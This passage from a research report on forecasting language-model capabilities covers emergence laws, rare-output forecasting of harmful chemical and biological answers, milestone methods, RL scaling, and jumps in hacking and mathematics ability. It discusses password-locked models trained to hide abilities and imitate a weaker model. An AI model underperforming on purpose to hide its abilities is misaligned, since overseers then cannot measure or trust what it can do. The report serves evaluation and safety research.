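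Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning all three Llama 2 sizes on different amounts of data, the researchers predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction because it applies to a larger model trained on the same text, which Meta never released. The prediction also covers only the point where scores begin to rise, not how good the model would be beyond it.

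### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have had the ability all along or learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues leave open which explains the shift. The difference matters in practice because if a few examples bring out an ability to write malware, the current model is already dangerous in the hands of anyone who can fine-tune it. If it takes 50,000 examples, the result may show only that the ability can be taught.

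In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models that they knew had a hidden ability. They trained the models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Recovering it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

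This suggests a rough check. If performance rises sharply after a handful of demonstrations and then levels off, the model probably had the ability already. If performance keeps climbing over thousands of examples, the model is probably learning the ability from them. The check is far from certain, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid the abilities by fine-tuning, and gaps that arise naturally may be harder to close. Poor demonstrations also recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used.

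That last result is a serious problem for forecasting abilities that exceed those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them. RL can sometimes replace demonstrations if testers can recognise a success, but the model must first succeed sometimes by chance. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. The method also needs a training set for the task, and a developer may reasonably hesitate to assemble thousands of worked examples of a dangerous task.

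### Extrapolating from the rarest outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single model that showed no harmful behavior in a developer's test of 1,000 queries would do something harmful when it received 100,000 queries of the same kind.

They measure the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if it is tiny, and look only at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In their data it usually followed

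−log Q(n) = c / n^b

This has the same form as the PassUntil formula, with the number of queries in place of model size. If the best query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the best in 1,000 has a probability of 1%, the formula gives 10% for the best in 10,000 and 32% for the best in 100,000. The form comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues fitted it to only the ten highest values, so one unusual query can noticeably change the forecast.

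They tested it on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers repeatedly and predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. These predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

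Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries by up to a thousandfold but kept the model fixed, so their results do not predict what a larger model will do. A forecaster can still follow their approach of looking at the most successful prompts instead of the average, since a new ability is likely to appear there first. Forecasters could also measure this tail of successful prompts in models of several sizes to see whether it moves steadily with compute, though the experiments did not test this.

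Their work also shows why a low predicted pass rate may not be reassuring. If a new model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a million attempts, and its users make 10 million attempts, about ten will succeed. This calculation works only if the test queries resemble the real ones. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better than a fixed set of queries suggests.

### Easier versions and subtasks

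When a task is too hard for every model, testers can make it easier by shortening the problem, giving hints, or splitting it into parts. Berti and colleagues describe how Zhang and others used simpler proxy tasks in 2024 to predict emergent abilities. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable. Testers can also give partial credit in a similar way, but a model can earn more of it without getting closer to a complete solution.

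The milestone method, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, splits a task into stages. Testers start the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply the pass rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task. If the model passes each of four stages 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Testing each stage 100 times takes 400 attempts and should yield about ten successes per stage, whereas testing the whole task would take 10,000 attempts on average to yield one success.

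Steady improvement on each stage of a task can look like a jump in performance on the whole task, as it can with long answers that must match exactly. If a task has four independent stages and successive models pass each stage 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the time, their pass rates on the whole task are 0.01%, 0.16%, 2.6% and 41%. A forecaster could extrapolate the stage scores, which are easy to measure, and multiply the results.

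The multiplication can give badly wrong estimates, however. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with actual results on ten multi-step tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task when a run had to pass every stage in order, but on seven when only the final answer counted. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low because the models had found routes that skipped or reordered the stages. The ten tasks were deliberately sequential, so the error would probably be worse for open-ended work such as hacking, where there are many ways to succeed.

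They also tested a method in which a human expert picks the most promising of several next steps the model suggests, and the model's estimated pass rate is reduced for every bit of help. This method did even worse. Its formula multiplies the estimate by at most one half at each step, even if the model's first suggestion was right, so a model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated pass rate of about 0.1%.

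Estimates are even less certain when a model fails every attempt at every stage. In the original DeepMind evaluation, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of the four stages of one task. From those 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated with 97.5% confidence how long the chance of completing the task stays below 1%. If each failure sends the model back to the start, it stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, they can guarantee this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as the situations a model reaches by itself, an assumption that Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

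For some abilities, researchers can look inside the model for a part of the mechanism that forms before the ability appears. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, rely on another head that attends to the previous token. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead time of about 15% of the training run. Such a warning is useful because the seed can strongly affect when a model learns something, as Baherwani and colleagues also found.

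The warning sign was unreliable on its own, though. Howe created an artificial language in which the earlier head was useful for another reason, and kept the models from developing induction. The sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, and only a rule that combined it with other evidence about the mechanism avoided these false alarms. Researchers know the mechanism behind induction, but they have no comparable account of how a model finds a flaw in unfamiliar software.

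### Tested reach and the next cluster

The methods differ greatly in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | Largest tested jump in training compute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | 2.5× | Up to 100,000 attempts per question |
| Repeated sampling on Pythia (Schaeffer and colleagues) | About 30× to 100× | Thousands of attempts per problem, on many checkpoints |
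| Emergence law (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9× to 4.3× | A training set for the task and many fine-tuning runs |
| Rare outputs (Jones and colleagues) | None (up to 1,000× in queries) | Measuring hundreds of queries precisely |
| Milestones (Højmark and colleagues) | None | About 100 attempts per stage, plus prepared starting points |

Replacing 100,000 Blackwell GPUs with 100,000 Rubin GPUs multiplies peak compute by 1.6 at 16 bits and by 3.5 at 8 bits. The emergence law's best results cover increases of that size. But developers usually enlarge their clusters when they buy new chips. Going from 100,000 Blackwell GPUs to 400,000 Rubin GPUs multiplies compute by 6.4 at 16 bits, and by 28 if the developer also switches from 16 to 8 bits. That is well beyond the range tested for the emergence law, and near the low end of the increases over which repeated sampling made successful predictions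 on Pythia.

Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a factor of four takes about ten months. Better algorithms and data shorten this. If they also triple efficiency each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same factor takes about six months. The methods are less reliable for growth that comes from better algorithms and data, because their tests kept the training recipe the same.

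A developer can reduce the gap in compute between the tested model and the finished one by testing checkpoints of the large run itself. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used a quarter of the final compute, and in the best case, the emergence law can predict across that gap. The developer gets the forecast after paying for a quarter of the run, but before the model is finished.

### Abilities nobody has thought to test

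With every method here, the forecaster must first choose a task. PassUntil requires a way to recognise a correct answer, the emergence law requires examples to train on, and Jones and colleagues have to name the behaviour they are looking for. The methods therefore cannot predict an ability that the forecaster has not thought of. A forecaster in 2020 would probably not have thought of the gain from chain-of-thought prompts, for example, because that technique became widely known only in 2022.

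Testing the finished model can still miss abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might bring it out. If nobody has imagined the ability, testers will not have looked for that prompt.

A forecaster can at least estimate how incomplete the list is. Suppose two teams independently list the new abilities that a larger model might have. The first names 40, the second names 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's abilities, so its 30 are probably about half of all the abilities that people could reasonably think of. That puts the total at about 60, of which the teams have listed 50. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will usually be too low here, because people in the same field tend to think of the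 same abilities and overlook the same ones.

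## Separating gains from scale and gains from other training

A large new model usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. Its developer may also have run more RL, chosen different training text, given it better tools, or allowed it more reasoning tokens per answer. A forecaster who mistakes the effects of these changes for effects of scale will overestimate what the next large cluster will add and underestimate small models that receive the same changes. The best way to separate the causes is to change one and hold the others fixed. Developers rarely publish such experiments, but comparisons between a few released models come close.

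### Equal loss, different ability

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the figures that Kaplan published in December. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, and the ability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's ECI.

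| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much a lower loss raises the score, because it was a larger model without the long reasoning of o1 and o3. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for 0.7 points. The other 21 points must have come from something the loss does not measure.

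The rate is unreliable. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, which at this rate should have raised the score by 50 points, but it rose by only 27. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points may have come from better post-training, or a given fall in loss may raise the score less at lower losses. This hardly matters for o3, because a loss difference of 0.002 would barely change the score at any plausible rate.

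Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Equal loss is still an imperfect sign of equal pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. More realistic differences, such as a change in the training objective, could also make a model look worse than another even if it is at least as good a starting point for RL.

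### Separating RL from thinking time

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 mostly rules out better text prediction as the cause of the gain, but leaves several other possible causes. Lorica credits much of the gain to RL. But o3 also reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a tenfold increase in both training compute for RL and reasoning at the time of use. Because both increased together, comparing the finished models cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes the same problem across the industry, since heavier RL, more compute at the time of use and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months.

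Epoch AI found that progress had not sped up on one measure, based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the gains on other tests depend on the tools and time that models have learned to use.

A tester can partly separate gains from scale and gains from other training by limiting how much a model may write. Suppose an older model scores 20% with short outputs and 25% with long ones, and its successor scores 30% and 60%. The successor gains 10 points with short outputs and 35 with long ones. Longer outputs add only 5 points to the older model's score, so most of the 35-point improvement comes from making better use of the extra length, which RL can teach.

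METR's note of 5 December uses a similar distinction to explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster without a matching change in the capability indices. As Techkoll describes it, both indices let models write long outputs, so a score depends on how well a model uses those outputs as well as how well it predicts text.

The explanation is plausible, but METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. METR suggests testing the hypothesis by limiting all of OpenAI's models to very short outputs. If it is right, scores should be nearly flat before 2026 and then rise steeply, as expected from the loss curve.

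### Estimates from many models

A single pair of models can be unusual. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, used 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

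ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c, the rate at which scores rise among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. It changed more when he used models from only one developer, though the error bars still included 52%.

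If the formula is right, lower loss accounts for the remaining 6.4 points a year. Some of that reduction in loss came from better text and better model designs rather than scale, as we would expect from Patel and Han's experiments at fixed compute, so larger training runs probably contributed less than half of the progress.

The other half also combines several causes, because the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including RL, thinking time and distillation. Only developers behind the leaders can distil stronger models, so the 52% may be too high for the leaders. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models.

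Anthropic's figures allow a much rougher version of the same calculation. According to 机器之心, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower (0.237 against 0.243) and its AECI score is 2.0 points higher (179.4 against 177.4). From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013, which would raise the score by 4.3 points at the same rate, but the score rose by 9.5. Just over half of the gain therefore came from other causes. The agreement with Ivanov is partly luck, because the share from other causes would be 77% if Fable 5.2 had beaten Opus 5.5 by 1 point and 32% if it had won by 3.

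### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If RL causes about as much progress as pretraining, forecasters need a way to predict its effects too. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate during RL:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The paper uses this curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run.

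The ceiling matters because the method that leads early can fall behind later. In this invented example, both methods start at 20% and B is 1.

| GPU-hours of RL | Method X (ceiling 60%, C_mid 10,000) | Method Y (ceiling 50%, C_mid 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 50% |

A developer who compared the methods at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose Y, but the other method would do better in a run ten times as long. The developer can use the curve to estimate both methods' ceilings before paying for the longer run.

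The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In its longest test, they fitted a curve to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This was a forecast of a large run, but only to twice the compute used for the fit.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that twofold extrapolations work well in mathematics but finds them less reliable for coding and planning, where training is noisier. It also tests a simpler rule, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both rules fitted the observed data almost perfectly, because the pass rate usually levels off only late in training, and most researchers can't afford to train that long.

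Long forecasts are very uncertain because two methods of extrapolation can nearly agree at one scale and differ widely at a larger one. Method X scores 40.0% at 10,000 GPU-hours and 46.7% at 20,000. At 40,000, the S-shaped curve predicts 52% and the simpler rule predicts 53%, a difference a tester could easily miss. At 1,000,000, they predict 60% and 84%.

Neither rule is designed to predict new abilities. Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on unseen questions of the same kind as the training questions, so a good fit shows how far training will improve a model on those tasks, but not what else the model will learn to do. A task the model never solves also produces no reward, so its curve has no early rise to extrapolate.

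RL also works better on a larger model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Some of the apparent gain from RL therefore depends on the compute already used in pretraining.

Growth in RL compute may also slow soon. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 10^24 for RL. Increasing RL a hundredfold, to 10^26, only doubles the total, but the next tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes this argument about 2025, when RL was catching up with pretraining. It concludes that if the catch-up soon ended, it would have moved the long-run trend forward once, by less than a year. A forecaster who extrapolated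 from that period would then overestimate later progress.

### Claude Mythos and hacking

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the best-known recent case of a dangerous ability appearing suddenly. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Its earlier model Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

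Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out gains from RL on ordinary software tasks. Such training gives a model practice in reading unfamiliar code, running it, and working out why it crashed, which are also the main skills needed to attack it. Training deliberately on cybersecurity tasks would also have been an easy way to raise scores. *How to game the METR plot*, written before Mythos, speculates that a developer could raise its models' time horizons by fine-tuning on such tasks, and that Anthropic's scores were lower because it avoided doing so.

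The jump was smaller on broad measures of ability. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this as six months of progress in two, while Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts it at more than eight. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the trend for the best models from all developers. They use the same Anthropic scores and differ only in comparing Mythos Preview with the whole industry rather than with Anthropic's earlier models.

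This supports the view that Anthropic was partly catching up. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale RL could explain both speedups, if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI.

Todd's other leading explanation is a much larger model. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times the size. A model that size would need five times the pretraining compute under the 6ND formula if the amount of text stayed the same, or 25 times if the text grew in proportion. Price is weak evidence of size, however, because a developer can charge more for a model that has no rival.

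Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. If better RL methods or faster research had caused the jump in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 should have improved too, unless Anthropic had finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before those improvements. A gain limited to Mythos is what one would expect if size was the main cause.

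AI-assisted research is a weaker explanation for this jump. In an informal survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Todd thinks they overestimated, and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who puts the figure at about 1.6. Because research also needs compute, Todd estimates that this productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. More importantly, Anthropic developed Mythos with the help of earlier models, which contributed less.

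The case for AI-assisted research is stronger for the models that followed. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that AI probably drove much of the speed-up, though no evidence was decisive, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests a jump at Mythos and then a somewhat steeper trend as staff began to use it, which fits the published scores.

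None of this explains why hacking improved so much more than the broad index. The reason may be that an attack takes many steps, so steady improvement looks like a jump, as it can on other multi-step tasks. If an attack takes ten independent steps, a general improvement that raises the reliability of each step from 60% to 97% would raise the attack's success rate from 0.6% to 74%. This fits Anthropic's account, but testing it would require success rates for the separate steps.

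The most likely explanation is therefore a much larger base model, combined with RL that taught it to work through long tasks. But the evidence on size is indirect, and most of it concerns general ability rather than hacking.

### OpenAI's mathematics results

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's models began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Techkoll reports one of the latest results, a disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports that the breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76. That is well below GPT-5.2's loss, which is direct evidence that pretraining improved in this case.

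The timing fits Pachocki's view that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, but it also fits newer RL being the cause, since the newest models have the newest version of both. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL, because a program can check many of the answers. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside guess at how OpenAI built its reasoning models, describes RL on automatically graded problems as one of the main ingredients. It is therefore harder to suppose that OpenAI gained this mathematical ability as a side effect, as Anthropic may have with hacking.

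Earlier evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training raised scores on hard mathematics problems far more than scores on knowledge. But o3 received a great deal of RL on a base model with a loss of 0.902, and no comparable run of discoveries followed. A better base model may have been necessary but not sufficient.

Even if the gain came mainly from pretraining, it may not have come mainly from scale. gw guesses that the model that solved one of the famous problems was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If gw is also right that OpenAI was catching up, that model's lower loss came from accumulated research and fixes to pretraining problems as well as from a larger run. OpenAI has not confirmed either point.

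A breakthrough may also come from making more attempts. An open problem needs only one correct proof, so a developer can let a model try thousands of times and keep an attempt that passes a check. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing a proof. An older model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have only a 5% chance with 5,000 attempts, but would reach 99% with 500,000. Without knowing how many attempts each model had, one can't tell how much of the breakthrough came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

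Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending on inference is probably not the main cause of recent AI progress in general. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon. OpenAI could make a similar check possible for open mathematical problems by publishing the cost of its failed attempts along with its successes.

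### Comparisons that would settle it

The most informative experiment would apply the same post-training to base models of different sizes, and both old and new post-training to the same base model. These invented scores on a set of hacking tasks show why both comparisons are necessary.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base | 5% | 20% |
| Larger base | 10% | 60% |

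A developer who moves from the smaller base with old post-training to the larger base with new post-training gains 55 points. The larger base adds 5 points under the old post-training and 40 under the new. No single share of the 55 points can be attributed to scale, because 35 of them appear only when the developer makes both changes. For a forecast, the individual scores are more useful than a share. If the next run will use a larger base with the new post-training, the relevant past gain from size is 40 points.

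Anthropic already has a set of models close to what this requires. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 entered post-training in the same batch, each built on a stronger base than the last. Kaplan compared how often they misbehave and found that misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable. If Anthropic published the four models' results on one set of hacking tasks, outsiders could see how hacking ability depends on the base. To complete the comparison, Anthropic could apply the post-training it used for Mythos Preview to the base of Opus 4.6, which would probably take far less compute than pretraining another model.

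For mathematics, OpenAI could apply GPT-6.2 Astra's post-training to GPT-5.2's base, then give the resulting model and Astra the same number of attempts at problems that nobody had solved when their training ended. If the model with the older base also solved many of them, Pachocki's account would be doubtful. If it solved almost none even with 100 times as many attempts, the case for pretraining would be strong.

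The experimenters would have to decide whether "the same post-training" means equal RL compute or an equal number of RL attempts. A base model that uses five times as many parameters per token needs five times the compute to generate each attempt, so with equal compute it gets only a fifth as many. Matching compute helps determine how a developer should divide a budget, while matching attempts is better for measuring the effect of size. Ideally, the experimenters would report both comparisons and repeat the smaller runs with several seeds, because chance can decide whether a model learns a task at all.

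Tools and thinking time are easier to separate, because testing them requires no new training. Evaluators can run the same test on each model with and without tools, and with short and long output limits. The effect of data is harder to isolate, because a developer would have to train two models that differ only in their data, for instance by leaving text on software security out of one. Few developers would do that at full size.

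These experiments would also help show how much further post-training can go without better base models, a question Larsen and colleagues leave open. They find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a forecaster who watches only for larger pretraining runs could miss the most important new ability, because a developer could produce it with a model it already has.

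## Extrapolating trends over time and the record of human forecasters

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a training run used, and even more rarely how the developer divided it between pretraining and RL. Release dates are public, though, and the best models' scores have risen steadily enough over time to extrapolate. This trend combines the effects of hardware, algorithms, data and post-training, so a forecaster can use it without separating them. But it describes the whole industry better than any one planned run.

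### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark makes a poor long-term measure, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's ECI avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

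C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low α.

Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Even if two models share no benchmarks, they can be compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both sets. The zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI uses the same kind of scale, adjusted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

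The fit uses neither dates nor compute, yet the ability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This steady rise makes the score on each benchmark follow an S-curve. The table shows a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.74 and an α of 4.

| Month | Ability of the best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.45 | 0.6% |
| −6 | 1.73 | 1.7% |
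| 0 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.28 | 13% |
| 12 | 2.55 | 32% |
| 18 | 2.83 | 58% |
| 24 | 3.10 | 81% |
| 30 | 3.38 | 93% |

The score goes from 5% to 90% in about 28 months, or 23 to 34 months given the uncertainty in the yearly rise. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted less than 10% at month 30. Someone who extrapolated that way would call the result emergent, although nothing unusual happened to the underlying ability.

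To predict the climb, a forecaster needs the benchmark's difficulty, which is hard to estimate while every model scores close to zero. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If a forecaster put the difficulty in the example at 3.20 instead of 2.74, the predicted date for reaching 90% would be ten months too late.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. An unexpected new ability would deviate from predictions in the same way, and the index is designed to average out such deviations.

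### A backtest of six methods

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared forecasts based on release dates with forecasts based on compute. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then repeated this with the two oldest groups and with the three oldest. They counted errors only for models that were the best of their time.

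Two of the six methods predicted the benchmark score directly from the date or the compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure was either the main combination of benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues had found or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

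| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods started from the release date. A leading model's release date probably reflects improvements in algorithms as well as compute, while the compute figure leaves out the improvements in algorithms. The advantage disappears for ordinary models, because developers also release small models long after larger ones. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, not just the best, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the date. Differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance, since there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

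In early 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents. Its low forecasts assume a simple set of tools, and its high forecasts assume the best elicitation methods published at the time.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Expected date of a strong result (95% interval) |
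|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Developers' best published scores around January 2026 were a little over 80%, including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their method to underestimate scores, because it ignored the gains from longer reasoning. Faulty questions may partly explain the shortfall, since they limit how high any model can score.

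The RE-Bench forecast looks about right, although the evidence comes from different tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models usually matched or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks. But the forecast's interval spanned almost eight years, so it would have been compatible with nearly any outcome.

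### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI lists METR's estimates as 5 minutes for GPT-4, 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.3 hours for GPT-5. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

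METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows tenfold each year instead of about threefold. A forecaster who extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at the seven-month rate would have predicted about 7.5 hours for November 2026. A four-month rate, which METR had already suggested might apply to models since 2024, would have given about 35 hours. The measured 27 hours is much closer to the second forecast, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

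Time horizons and the ECI largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58) predicts a model's horizon in minutes fairly well from its ability C, so a steady rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. With ability rising 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Both measures rely heavily on programming and other tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

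Models have performed worse on messier work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any 27-hour piece of someone's job.

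### If compute grows more slowly

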